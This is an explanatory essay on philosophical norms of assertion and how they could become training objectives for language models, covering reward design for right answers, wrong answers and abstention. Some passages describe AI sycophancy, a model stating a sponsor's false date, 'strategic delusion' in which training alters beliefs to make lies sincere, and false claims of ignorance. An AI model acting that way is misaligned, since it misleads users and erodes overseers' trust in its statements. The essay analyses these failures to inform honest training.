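# Truth, belief and knowledge norms of assertion as training objectives for AI

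## Norms of assertion and how language models are trained

An assertion is a statement that a speaker presents as true and can be held to account for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) gives the example of a person who claims that oranges are citruses. Someone who says the same words to test a microphone asserts nothing. A norm of assertion is a rule for when a speaker may assert something. Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker may do so only if the statement is true, only if the speaker believes it, or only if the speaker knows it.

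Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in sentences that look like assertions, and the people who train them must choose which answers to reinforce. A model's training objective is the quantity that training pushes it to increase, such as a reward for each correct answer. An objective based on the truth norm would reward correct answers. One based on the belief norm would reward answers that match what the model internally represents as true, and one based on the knowledge norm would reward the model for declining to answer when it does not know.

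### What the norm governs

A norm of assertion concerns the kind of fault people have in mind when they say "You shouldn't have said that if you didn't know." Greenberg, in *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion*, calls this kind of wrongness distinctively epistemic, meaning that it has to do with truth, evidence and knowledge. It is separate from rudeness, immorality and unhelpfulness. Telling a host that the soup is cold may be tactless, and telling a lost driver the height of the nearest hill is unhelpful, but both remarks may be well founded. According to the chapter *Norms of Assertion*, all parties to the debate accept that a speaker may rightly break such a norm when a life is at stake.

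Philosophers dispute what kind of rule the norm of assertion is. Timothy Williamson, whose 1996 article "Knowing and Asserting" set off the present debate, compares it to a rule of chess. The rule that bishops may move only diagonally is part of what makes something a bishop move, and being subject to the norm is likewise part of what makes an utterance an assertion. Pagin and Marsili object, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?*, that chess players seldom disagree about the rules and can look them up, whereas philosophers cannot agree on the rule for assertion even though they make assertions every day. Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, looks instead for a social norm, a shared expectation that a community enforces, however mildly. Greenberg denies that assertion has any special norm. He thinks the general rule against acting on epistemically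 faulty beliefs is enough, since speaking is a way of acting. He grants, though, that the rival positions can be restated in his terms, as views about which beliefs are too faulty to act on, so the dispute over the norm's status has little effect on the dispute over its content.

### Four candidate norms

The *truth norm* is to assert something only if it is true. Its main defender, Matthew Weiner, argued for it in 2005 using predictions and claims about the past that go beyond the record. People often make both kinds of claim properly without knowing that they are right. The norm requires evidence only indirectly, because speakers need evidence to tell which claims are true.

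The *belief norm* is to assert something only if you believe it. In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) defend an unusual version of it, on which belief requires little confidence. Kent Bach had earlier derived the knowledge norm by combining a belief norm for assertion with the rule that you should believe only what you know. Greenberg sides with critics who think the derivation equivocates between two senses of "must", a moral one for sincerity and an epistemic one for belief.

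The *knowledge norm* is to assert something only if you know it. Williamson is its main defender, and Benton's *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion* is a recent, concise defense of it.

The *justified-belief norm* is to assert something only if you believe it on good grounds. The assertion may turn out to be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* credits the norm to Jonathan Kvanvig. Igor Douven and Jennifer Lackey defend similar norms that require good grounds but not belief. Lackey considers speakers who recognize that the evidence for a claim is strong and assert it even though, for reasons unrelated to evidence, they cannot bring themselves to believe it.

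Philosophers call the truth and knowledge norms factive, because no false assertion can satisfy them, and the other two non-factive. The four norms differ in when they permit a railway clerk to tell a traveller, "The last train leaves at 23:10."

| The clerk's situation | Truth | Belief | Justified belief | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reads the time from the current timetable, which is right | kept | kept | kept | kept |
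| She reads it from the current timetable, which has a misprint | broken | kept | kept | broken |
| Unknown to her the timetable is last year's, but this time has not changed | kept | kept | kept | broken |
| She has a hunch, believes it, and happens to be right | kept | kept | broken | broken |
| She believes the train leaves at 22:50 and means to mislead; 23:10 is correct | kept | broken | broken | broken |

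The third row is a Gettier case, named after Edmund Gettier. The belief is true and well grounded, but it is true by luck, so most philosophers would not call it knowledge. The misprint case is the most disputed, because both factive norms count the clerk's statement as improper even though she did all that anyone could ask of her.

### Three arguments for the knowledge norm

Williamson's first argument concerns lotteries. Suppose a ticket-holder says "My ticket did not win" after the draw but before anyone has announced the result, based only on the odds, and the ticket did lose. The assertion still seems wrong to Williamson. The truth norm cannot explain why, since the statement is true and the statistical evidence for it is excellent. The knowledge norm can explain it if nobody can know from the odds alone that a particular ticket lost.

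Many people hear nothing wrong with asserting that a lottery ticket will lose. Benton himself gives lottery cases little weight, because even some defenders of the knowledge norm don't share the intuition that such assertions are wrong. Mandelkern and Dorst describe Miriam, who holds one ticket out of 2,000 and has entered the lottery instead of saving for retirement. Her friend Lucy tells her, "You're not going to win the lottery!" The claim is 99.95% likely to be true. By the usual standards Lucy does not know it, but she seems to have spoken perfectly well.

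The second argument starts from an oddity that G. E. Moore noticed. "It is raining, but I do not know that it is" sounds absurd, yet it is not a contradiction, because it can rain without the speaker knowing. Benton points out that the same words sound fine inside a conditional, as in "If it is raining but I do not know it, I will get soaked." The knowledge norm explains the absurdity. To know the whole sentence, a speaker would have to know that it is raining, but then the second half, which denies this knowledge, would be false. Nobody can know a falsehood, so nobody can know the whole sentence, and under the knowledge norm nobody may assert it. The truth norm does not rule out the assertion, because the sentence can be true.

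Mandelkern and Dorst answer that the same reasoning would require speakers to be absolutely certain before they said even where they had parked the car. "John will bring Indian food, but there's the tiniest chance that he won't" sounds just as bad, and so does a flat claim followed by "but I wouldn't bet my life on it." They also describe a game-show contestant who has to name the year in which a war began. She may say that she does not know and, when the host tells her to guess, "The war started in 1760," but she cannot join the two in one sentence. If lack of knowledge made the joint sentence improper, it ought to make the guess improper too. They suggest instead that a speaker must act, for the length of the assertion, as if absolutely certain. They admit that they cannot say why such a rule would exist, so it is closer to a summary of the data than to an explanation of them.

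The third argument is that "How do you know?" is nearly always a fair response to an assertion, even when the speaker has said nothing about knowledge. Benton orders the challenges by force. "How do you know?" implicitly questions the speaker's authority, "Do you know that?" questions it openly, and "You don't know that!" denies it. The knowledge norm predicts this ordering. Graham sees force in the simple reply that "How do you know?" asks for reasons, though he does not rest his case on it. Once a speaker has given excellent reasons, nobody says "Yes, but how do you *know*?" Mandelkern and Dorst use such challenges as evidence against the knowledge norm. "Do you know that?" is an ordinary response to a flat statement, while "Do you think that?" sounds strange. They take this to show that listeners already assume the speaker believes the statement, and so have no need to ask, but do not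 already assume the speaker knows it.

These replies rest on the view that assertion requires only weak belief. Suppose Liam thinks there is a 55% chance that John will bring Indian food to dinner, 25% Chinese, 15% Thai and 5% Italian. If someone asks what John will bring, Liam can naturally say "He'll bring Indian". Mandelkern and Dorst give an example with a lower probability, in which Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in a lottery and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. They consider "It'll be Claire" an acceptable answer to who will win, though her chance is only one in four. On this account, speakers trade accuracy against informativeness. "John will bring something" is certain but uninformative, so it makes sense to risk a more specific claim. The resulting norm is to say the strongest thing you believe about the question.

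Defenders of the knowledge norm reply that these are predictions and guesses, which have looser rules. Mandelkern and Dorst reasonably ask for a way to tell these apart from assertions without assuming the norm in dispute. In their examples, though, the listener can usually see that nobody is in a position to know, or has openly asked for a guess. Where listeners cannot see this, the evidence favors the knowledge norm. For example, a person who is unsure when a meeting starts will say "I don't know" when asked. Benton observes that this fully excuses the person from answering, even though the question was about the meeting and not about anyone's knowledge. Mandelkern and Dorst allow for such cases by letting the standard vary with context, so that a witness under oath should say only what she knows.

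Graham raises a different difficulty. Even if Benton is right about all the conversational evidence, it shows only that speakers *represent themselves* as knowing what they assert, and it is a further step to say that they *may not* assert without knowing. A norm would explain the representation, but so might grammar. Peter van Elswyk has proposed that a plain declarative sentence carries a silent "I know", which would make the absurdity of Moore's sentence a fact about meaning. Mandelkern and Dorst doubt this proposal, since the contestant who has just confessed ignorance can say "The war started in 1760" but can hardly say "I know that the war started in 1760." Graham needs only the possibility of some such explanation, and on that he seems right. The linguistic evidence tells us much more about what a flat statement conveys to a listener than about what a speaker is allowed to say.

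### Breaking the norm and deserving blame

Defenders of factive norms usually say that the clerk with the misprinted timetable broke the norm but should not be blamed for it. Similarly, a driver whose newly serviced speedometer shows 55 when she is doing 65 is speeding but has an excuse. Williamson accordingly separates *permissible* assertions, which satisfy the norm, from *reasonable* ones, which the speaker has good reason to think satisfy it. Benton adds that any norm gives rise to a secondary norm of guidance. If the rule is to assert only what you know, a person trying to follow it will keep quiet whenever she judges that she does not know. Blame depends on whether the speaker complied with this secondary norm. The clerk did, but the hunch-follower did not if she recognised her hunch as a hunch.

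Critics such as Lackey and Mikkel Gerken object that this multiplies the senses in which an assertion can be proper, or that it could be used to defend almost any norm against almost any counterexample. Graham prefers a different distinction, in which the best assertions express knowledge but permissible ones need less. Marsili similarly treats truth as the aim of assertion and not as a rule, so a speaker who aims at truth and misses, like an archer who misses the target, has failed but has not broken a rule. Surveys of how ordinary people judge such cases are relevant to choosing between these views, but their results conflict.

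### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train it in stages.

In the first stage, pre-training, the model is trained to predict text. The training software gives the model a passage and computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.22 if that probability was 0.8, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. The software then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over a body of text that can run to several petabytes (Almotahari 2025, *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*). The loss does not measure truth, so where the text repeats a popular misconception,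 the model lowers its loss by predicting the misconception.

A pre-trained model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. In the second stage, fine-tuning on examples, developers therefore collect prompts paired with good responses that people have written or approved, and train the model to predict those responses, using the same loss as in pre-training.

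In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. A grader gives each answer a score, called the reward, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The training objective is now the expected reward, which is the average score of the model's answers, weighted by how often the model would give each one. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, a model that is right six times in ten has an expected reward of 0.6. For mathematics or code, the grader can be a program that checks the result. For open-ended questions, it is often a second model trained on human judgements about which of two answers is better.

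A norm of assertion can influence pre-training only slightly, through the choice of texts. It can influence fine-tuning more, because the people who write the examples can follow whichever norm they choose. But the model may still not follow the norm that the writers followed. For example, a writer who knows the date of an obscure treaty follows the knowledge norm by stating it in an example, but a model whose weights do not encode the date learns from that example to give a date anyway.

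Norms of assertion apply most naturally to reinforcement learning, where a grader scores what the model itself has said. A grader with an answer key can enforce something like the truth norm, and one that gives credit for "I don't know" comes closer to the knowledge norm. To enforce the belief norm, a grader would need some measure of the model's internal state. Human raters without an answer key reward what seems true to them, which matches none of the four norms. Even a perfect grader makes some answers more likely than others without forbidding any, so a norm built into a reward works more like Marsili's aim than Williamson's rule.

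### Whether a model's outputs are assertions

All this assumes that it makes sense to hold a model's sentences to a norm for speakers. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that current systems cannot assert. They require that a speaker's outputs have the function of describing how things are, and that those who deal with the speaker be able to sanction it. A model that has only been pre-trained fails the first requirement, since the only function of its outputs is to be probable text. Fine-tuning a model for correctness may give its outputs a descriptive function, but the model still fails the second requirement.

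Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out the reasoning about sanctions in detail. Listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn accept that chatbots can meet the first condition, and that some may meet the second, because training on human ratings shapes what a model says. They deny that chatbots meet the third. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting bad readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses. It responds to criticism but is not harmed by it, and nobody would say that it makes assertions. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something for loss of credibility to be bad for it.

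Williams and Bayne think this treats assertion too much as all or nothing. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day only partly grasps what she is saying, has little idea of what her listener believes, and has no reputation to lose. They call her a proto-asserter. They argue that chatbots are also partway to asserting, but with different strengths. Unlike the thermometer, chatbots can explain and defend their claims, retract them, and switch between stating facts and telling stories. The main weakness of this proposal is that it does not say how much partial asserting is enough for a norm to apply. Butlin and Viebahn's proposal is weakest in its reliance on interests, which they do not explain. More capable models will not settle whether chatbots assert, since the condition that Butlin and Viebahn say chatbots fail does not depend on fluency or accuracy.

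Almotahari argues on ethical grounds that language models cannot assert. In his sense, asserting means passing on knowledge as a cooperative speaker does. Cooperation involves respect, which is a disposition to give proper weight to what one's partner wants from the conversation and to act on it. Respect of this kind calls for respect in return. He argues that we owe language models none, so they cannot have been showing it to us and therefore cannot assert. He concedes that his use of "assertion" is partly a terminological decision. A reader who uses the word more broadly can accept much of the argument and still say that language models make assertions.

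A developer can train a model to follow a norm of assertion without first settling whether the model makes assertions. People want a station clock to be right even though they do not think it asserts the time. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, whom Williams and Bayne discuss, make the idea more precise. They argue that a machine's output can count as "quasi-testimony" if its makers designed it to resemble testimony and it conforms to an epistemic norm modelled on the human one. The people who chose the norm and trained the model to follow it can then be held accountable, even if, as Butlin and Viebahn hold, the model itself cannot be.

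However, the four norms do not transfer equally well to language models. Whether a sentence is true depends on the sentence and the world, so developers can apply the truth norm to a chatbot just as they would to a clerk. The other three norms refer to the speaker's own belief, grounds or knowledge, so developers can train a model to follow them only if something inside the model can stand in for the belief, grounds or knowledge.

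## From a norm for speakers to a goal for training

To apply a norm of assertion to a language model, a developer has to turn a rule about what a speaker may say into a number that training can increase. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues worked through much of this problem in *Truthful AI* (2021), before chatbots were widely used. They leave open how to decide what an AI system believes, but they expect a good method to attribute beliefs that predict what the system does in situations where it acts competently, and that correspond to the computations causing the behavior. If something inside a model meets both conditions, a developer can translate all four norms into training objectives, although some are much easier to enforce than others.

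### From norm to reward

The developer first asks what property the norm requires of an output, then finds a signal, such as a score, that is higher for outputs with that property. Someone or something then has to check whether a given output has it.

The truth norm requires a statement to match the world. Training can reward each true answer, and the checker needs only a source of facts, such as an answer key, a reference work or a person with time to look things up. Evans and colleagues give the example of a system that says "It's a bird." One checks the statement by looking at the object, regardless of what the system believes.

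The belief norm requires a model's statements to match its internal state. An answer key cannot show whether a model complies, because a sincere mistake satisfies the norm. That depends on the internal state, which researchers try to infer from the model's probabilities, activity inside the network, or the consistency of its answers.

The justified-belief norm adds that the belief must rest on good grounds. A railway clerk can point to the timetable. A model that has looked something up can cite the document, and a checker can read it to see whether it supports the claim. When a model answers from its weights, nobody can easily trace the claim to the training passages it came from, so the checker has to judge whether the evidence available to the model favored the claim.

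The knowledge norm demands truth and good grounds, and it also rules out beliefs that are true by luck. One practical stand-in for knowledge is reliability. A model counts as knowing the year of a treaty if it consistently gives the right year, however the question is worded. The checker needs a source of facts and a measure of the model's reliability. The signal must also give some credit for "I don't know", since otherwise the model loses nothing by guessing. The amount of credit sets a confidence threshold, and answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above it.

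| Norm | Property of the output | Signal that could reward it | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Matches the world | Reward for each true answer | A source of facts |
| Belief | Matches the model's internal state | Reward for agreement between the two | A reading of the internal state |
| Justified belief | Matches an internal state that rests on good grounds | Reward for claims that the model believes and the evidence supports | A reading of the internal state and a view of the model's evidence |
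| Knowledge | True, believed, well grounded and not lucky | Reward for right answers, with some credit for abstaining | A source of facts and a measure of reliability |

### Six answers to one question

Suppose a small road bridge opened in 1911, and someone asks a chatbot what year it opened. The chatbot might reach its answer in any of six ways.

- *The solid record.* Several reliable local histories in the training text give 1911. The model represents 1911 as the year and says "1911".
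- *The bad web page.* The model learned the date from a single page that gets most of its dates wrong, though not this one. The model represents 1911 as the year and says "1911".
- *The lucky guess.* The model assigns a probability of 12% to 1911 and slightly less to several other years. It says "1911".
- *The flattering agreement.* The model represents 1908 as the year. The user adds, "It was 1911, wasn't it?" and the model says "Yes, 1911".
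- *The shared misprint.* All the reference works copied 1917 from one misprinted report. The model represents 1917 as the year and says "1917".
- *The deliberate falsehood.* The model represents 1911 as the year, but its instructions favor the date on a sponsor's plaque. It says "1917".

| Answer | Truth | Belief | Justified belief | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid record: "1911" | kept | kept | kept | kept |
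| Bad web page: "1911" | kept | kept | broken | broken |
| Lucky guess: "1911" | kept | broken | broken | broken |
| Flattering agreement: "1911" | kept | broken | broken | broken |
| Shared misprint: "1917" | broken | kept | kept | broken |
| Deliberate falsehood: "1917" | broken | broken | broken | broken |

Both answers of "1917" break the truth norm and the knowledge norm, since both require a statement to be true. The norms differ only on statements that are true but not known, which here are the bad web page, the lucky guess and the flattering agreement. A test containing only wrong answers therefore cannot show which norm a model follows, or which one the model's critics have in mind.

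The truth and belief norms disagree about answers that are true but that the model doesn't believe, and about answers that are false but that it does believe. A grader with an answer key gives full marks to a model that flatters a user by agreeing with a true claim it believes is false, and no marks to a model that sincerely repeats a misprint. A grader that compares statements with the model's internal states does the reverse. Training for accuracy and training for honesty can therefore push the same model in opposite directions on the same question.

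The lucky guess is harder to classify than it appears in the table. Assigning an answer a 12% probability is not believing it in the ordinary sense. But on the weak account of belief that Mandelkern and Dorst defend, Claire's one-in-four chance of winning was enough to support "It'll be Claire". If 12% is also enough for a best guess, the lucky guess follows the belief norm. A developer who rewards agreement between statements and internal states has to decide how strong an internal state must be to count.

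Hedging changes the verdict because it changes what the model presents as true. "My best guess is 1911, but I'm not sure" is a statement about the model's guess. In the lucky-guess case it is true and well grounded, so it satisfies all four norms. "It was probably 1911" claims more, and at 12% the model isn't justified in saying it. Evans and colleagues similarly allow that a statement more than 50% likely to be true could be unacceptable if its wording suggested much more confidence.

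The bad web page shows how hard it can be to measure reliability. A developer who asks about this bridge a hundred times will get "1911" each time and may conclude that the model knows the answer. The fault appears only when the developer also asks about other dates the model learned from the same page. Asking about history in general may hide the fault, because the model gets most of those questions right. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. A single belief belongs to many classes of belief, and its reliability depends on which class one chooses.

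### Truthful, honest and undeluded systems

Evans and colleagues define three properties of an AI system, which they also write as logical formulas.

- A system is *truthful* if, for every statement S, the system states S only if S is true.
- A system is *honest* if, for every S, the system states S only if it believes S.
- A system is *undeluded* if, for every S, the system believes S only if S is true.

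Truthfulness corresponds to the truth norm, and honesty to the belief norm. Being undeluded is a property of beliefs, so it corresponds to no norm of assertion. An honest system believes whatever it states, and whatever an undeluded system believes is true, so a system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful. But a truthful system need not be honest, as the flattering agreement shows.

Evans and colleagues think that a fully truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest. This is plausible for a system that answers thousands of varied questions. A model may state a truth it disbelieves once or twice, but it could hardly answer every question truthfully unless something inside it tracked the truth, and a good method of attributing beliefs would probably count that as the model's belief.

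None of the three definitions mentions grounds, so none corresponds to the knowledge norm. The model that relied on the bad web page is truthful, honest and undeluded about the bridge, but it does not know the date.

The definitions also don't require the system to say anything. Evans and colleagues warn that a system with no beliefs and no statements trivially satisfies all three. Each definition has the form "only if", so only a statement or a belief can violate it. A system that never speaks therefore counts as truthful and honest, but it may not be undeluded, since it can still have false beliefs.

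Their remedy is to raise both the probability that whatever the system states is true and the probability that it would state any given truth if asked. They compare these goals to soundness and completeness in logic, where a sound set of rules proves only truths and a complete set proves every truth. In response to suitable questions, a system that fully met both goals would state something if and only if it was true.

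### Norms for single statements and scores for many

A norm applies to each assertion separately, whereas a training objective is an average over many answers. Suppose a chatbot is asked 1,000 questions about the opening dates of bridges. It knows 600 of the answers and would guess the rest correctly one time in ten. If it answers everything, it gets 640 right and 360 wrong. If it declines whenever it does not know, it gets 600 right and none wrong.

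If each right answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the guessing chatbot averages 0.64 and the careful one 0.60. This objective favors the chatbot that breaks the truth norm 360 times over the one that never breaks it, even though it looks like a translation of that norm. The developer could instead reward the share of statements that are true. The careful chatbot then scores 100% and the guessing one 64%, but a chatbot that answers only the one question it is most sure of also scores 100%.

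One objective encourages guessing and the other encourages silence. A workable objective has to set one penalty for wrong answers and another for withheld ones, and the norms supply neither. They sort statements into proper and improper, but they don't specify how many useful answers would make up for one falsehood. The developer also can't restore the strictness of a norm by making the penalty for falsehood enormous. A model is never certain of being right, so a large enough penalty would train it to say almost nothing.

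Evans and colleagues accept this for truthfulness but not for honesty. They use "truthful" for systems that rarely state falsehoods, since nobody can make many statements without ever being wrong. They reserve "honest" for completely honest systems, which they think may be possible to build. The difference makes sense because whether a statement is true depends partly on facts the system may not have access to, while whether it matches the system's beliefs depends only on the system.

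Norms of assertion also forbid some assertions without requiring any. A guest who changes the subject when asked what year a bridge opened may be rude, but she has broken no norm of assertion. Mandelkern and Dorst's version of the belief norm is an exception, because it requires speakers to say the strongest thing they believe about the question. A model that followed it and believed the bridge opened in a particular year would have to say so.

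A model that represents 1911 as the correct year but says "I don't know" makes a false statement about itself, which breaks all four norms. Replying "I'd rather not answer" would avoid the false statement. If a grader records both replies as abstentions, rewarding abstention may teach the model to claim ignorance it does not have. Detecting this would require measuring what the model could have answered.

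Rewards are even harder to control when they depend on human raters. In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) argue that training on human ratings is poorly suited to rewarding truth. They cite an experiment by Wu and Aji in which raters preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. They also cite work by Sharma and colleagues on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. Raters are more likely to prefer responses that match the user's views, and both people and the models that stand in for them sometimes prefer agreement to correctness. An answer that agrees with the year a user suggests, in order to flatter them, would do well with such raters, and might do so even if the year were wrong. "I don't know" might do badly because it is short and disappointing.

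### Training can change what the model believes

A norm for human speakers takes the speaker's beliefs as given and regulates what she says. Training adjusts the weights that produce both the model's statements and its internal states, so it can make the two agree by changing either one.

Suppose a tourist board has put the wrong date, 1917, on all its signs and gives high ratings to a chatbot that repeats it. To make the chatbot honest, the developer adds a reward for agreement between its statements and its internal states. The chatbot can earn both rewards by coming to represent 1917 as the correct year. Its deliberate falsehood then becomes a sincere mistake, and the answer satisfies the belief norm it previously violated, although the user reads the same words.

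Evans and colleagues call this strategic delusion. They think it could arise by accident during training or be induced by a developer, perhaps by temporarily altering a system's beliefs only in conversations where a falsehood would be profitable. They base this on an argument about incentives, not on experiments. A reward for agreement between statement and belief might just as easily change the statement as the belief, and which one changes probably depends on the relative size of the rewards and on how the developer reads the system's internal state. Still, the argument shows that an honesty objective needs something else to keep the beliefs accurate. A truth objective does not have this weakness, provided its source of facts is sound.

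They give two more reasons not to rely on honesty alone. First, a developer who wanted a system that could lie undetected might make its internal workings as hard to interpret as possible. Second, it may be unclear whose beliefs matter when several AI systems work together. If a company spokesperson sincerely passes on something her colleagues know to be false, people might say the company lied even though she did not. A network of AI systems could produce falsehoods in the same way, without any one part stating something it disbelieved.

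These are good reasons to judge AI systems by the truth of their statements, but a regulator does not always know the truth either. Evans and colleagues therefore adjust their proposal to target *negligent falsehoods*, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognized as such. The standard refers to likelihood because nobody can enforce a rule against falsehoods that nobody has recognized. An assessor of negligence should consider what information the system had and what current AI can understand, but not why the system made the statement.

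This standard gives different verdicts on the bridge examples than the truth norm does. The shared misprint passes, because all the available information pointed to 1917. The lucky guess fails, though true, because an unhedged "1911" was 88% likely to be wrong. The flattering agreement fails if the system's information favored 1908. The bad web page fails only if current AI could have recognized the page as unreliable, so the same answer might pass one year and fail a few years later.

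These verdicts are closest to the version of the justified-belief norm that Douven and Lackey defend, which requires good grounds but not belief. Evans and colleagues thus make truth the goal but require only that each statement have good grounds. Graham and Marsili make a similar distinction for human speakers.

### What developers' published rules require

In May 2024, OpenAI released a first draft of the Model Spec, its rules for model behavior, with *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), and it has revised the document several times since. The rules are a target for its models and do not guarantee what they do. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), by two OpenAI employees, calls the document a "north star" and presents tests of how well models follow it.

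Anthropic has a comparable document, a "constitution" of behavioral principles that it uses to train Claude, according to *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow their developers' rules. Anthropic researchers Amanda Askell and colleagues had already defined honesty for AI systems in 2021. In the passage that Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues quote, Askell and colleagues write that a system should first give accurate information. It should also be right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and express appropriate uncertainty without misleading people.

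The rules in these documents draw on different norms.

| Rule | Source | Nearest norm |
|---|---|---|
| Do not make intentionally untrue statements | OpenAI, October 2025 | Belief |
| Do not withhold information that would change the user's understanding | OpenAI, October 2025 | None, since it requires speech |
| On factual questions, use evidence from reliable sources | OpenAI, October 2025 | Justified belief |
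| Avoid factual errors | OpenAI, February 2025 | Truth |
| Express uncertainty | OpenAI, February 2025 | Knowledge |
| Give accurate information | Askell and colleagues, 2021 | Truth |
| Be right 80% of the time at 80% confidence | Askell and colleagues, 2021 | None, since it concerns many statements together |

The first of these rules comes from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), under the heading "Do not lie". It is slightly weaker than the belief norm because, as Evans and colleagues note, people usually define a lie as an intentional falsehood that the speaker does not believe. On a literal reading, then, the rule prohibits the deliberate falsehood but not the flattering agreement, which happens to be true. The same heading also covers "lying by omission", which means deliberately withholding information that matters to the user. No norm of assertion forbids this, because a speaker who leaves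 something out has not asserted it. OpenAI's rule therefore partly solves the silence problem, since a model cannot satisfy it just by saying as little as possible.

OpenAI's examples treat honesty as a default that others can switch off. In one, a developer wants to hide from users that its bot, Fred, is built on GPT-4, so it instructs Fred to say that it does not know whether it is. When a user asks, OpenAI counts "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred" as a compliant answer, though it warns that using a model to mislead people may violate its usage policies. The reply is a false claim of ignorance and breaks all four norms. Philosophers accept that a speaker may break a norm of assertion when a life is at stake, but the reason here is to protect a trade secret.

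In another example, a user asks for invented government statistics for a satirical article. OpenAI says that supplying them is not lying, because the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. This fits the philosophical account better, because the chatbot does not present the figures as true. It therefore asserts nothing, and the norms of assertion do not apply.

The rules also differ in rank. OpenAI gives each one a level of authority, and since September 2025 the order from highest to lowest has been root, system, developer, user and guideline, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). In the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the blogger thezvi, "Do not lie" and the rule against factual errors were at the user level, and "Express uncertainty" was one step lower, among the guidelines. The rule closest to the knowledge norm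 therefore had less authority than the rules closest to the belief and truth norms. By October 2025, the user-level rule on lying also required the assistant to clarify uncertainty whenever needed, which narrowed the gap. OpenAI's August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

The October 2025 version also ranks outcomes for cases where a straight answer would reveal information the assistant must protect, such as explicitly confidential instructions or a recipe for a chemical weapon. From best to worst, they are a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, a lie of commission and disclosure of the information. OpenAI gives the example of an assistant with confidential instructions never to use the word "delve". If a user guesses at the wording of the instructions, even a refusal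 can confirm a correct guess. When the user demands a yes or no on whether the assistant has recently seen a phrase that appears in the instructions, OpenAI accepts a false "no".

This ranking has five grades where a norm has two, and it places a lie above a true answer that gives away a secret. It separates withheld answers from lies but omits honest mistakes, so it doesn't settle whether "I don't know" is better than a sincere but shaky answer of "1917". A separate rule about uncertainty covers hedging.

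Askell and colleagues use "honesty" more broadly than Evans and colleagues. They would say that the model that repeats the shared misprint fails at the most basic level of honesty because its information is inaccurate, whereas Evans and colleagues would call it entirely honest. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues rightly complain that developers often conflate honesty and truthfulness in this way. A developer who reports that training has made a model "more honest" may mean that it gets more answers right, that it contradicts its internal states less often, or that it declines more questions.

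Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also doubt that a model can honestly express uncertainty. They point out that a model could be certain, in the sense of assigning a high probability, that its next words should be "I'm not sure". It could also waver between several answers, each phrased with complete confidence. The wording would not show how likely the answer is to be right in either case. They conclude that honest reports of uncertainty would require introspection, which language models are not capable of.

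The distinction between how confident a model sounds and how confident it is in its answer counts heavily against training it to sound uncertain by showing it examples of uncertain-sounding text. But the paper's conclusion is too strong. A reward that depends on how often the model is right could teach it to match its wording to its reliability, whether or not one calls this introspection. The paper also cites Krause and colleagues, who found that better agreement between confident wording and correct answers came largely from getting more answers right, and much less from sounding unsure in the right places. If that result holds widely, much of what looks like progress toward the knowledge norm is progress toward the truth norm.

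## The mathematics of rewarding right answers, wrong answers and silence

A developer who grades a model's answers has to assign scores to right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. These three scores determine how sure the model must be for answering to have a higher expected score than abstaining.

### The confidence threshold

Suppose a right answer earns *a* points, a wrong answer costs *b* points and "I don't know" earns *c* points. Let *p* be the probability that the model's best answer is right. Answering earns *a* with probability *p* and loses *b* with probability 1 − *p*, while abstaining always earns *c*. On average, answering pays better when

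*pa* − (1 − *p*)*b* > *c*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*a* + *b*) > *b* + *c*, and so

*p* > (*b* + *c*) / (*a* + *b*)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. The table gives this threshold for three sets of numbers and applies each set to the two chatbots from the bridge example. Both know 600 of 1,000 opening dates and have a one-in-ten chance of being right on each of the other 400, but one guesses at those and the other declines to answer.

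| Right (*a*) | Wrong (*b*) | Abstain (*c*) | Threshold | Guesser's average | Careful chatbot's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.76 |

With a threshold of 0, a model should always guess, because a wrong answer scores no lower than silence. If a wrong answer loses a point, the model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. Also giving 0.4 points for an abstention raises the threshold to 1.4/2, or 0.7. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this last set of payoffs as its main setting and states them to models in the prompt.

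A small penalty for wrong answers is enough to stop the wildest guesses. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right breaks even when a wrong answer loses a ninth of a point.

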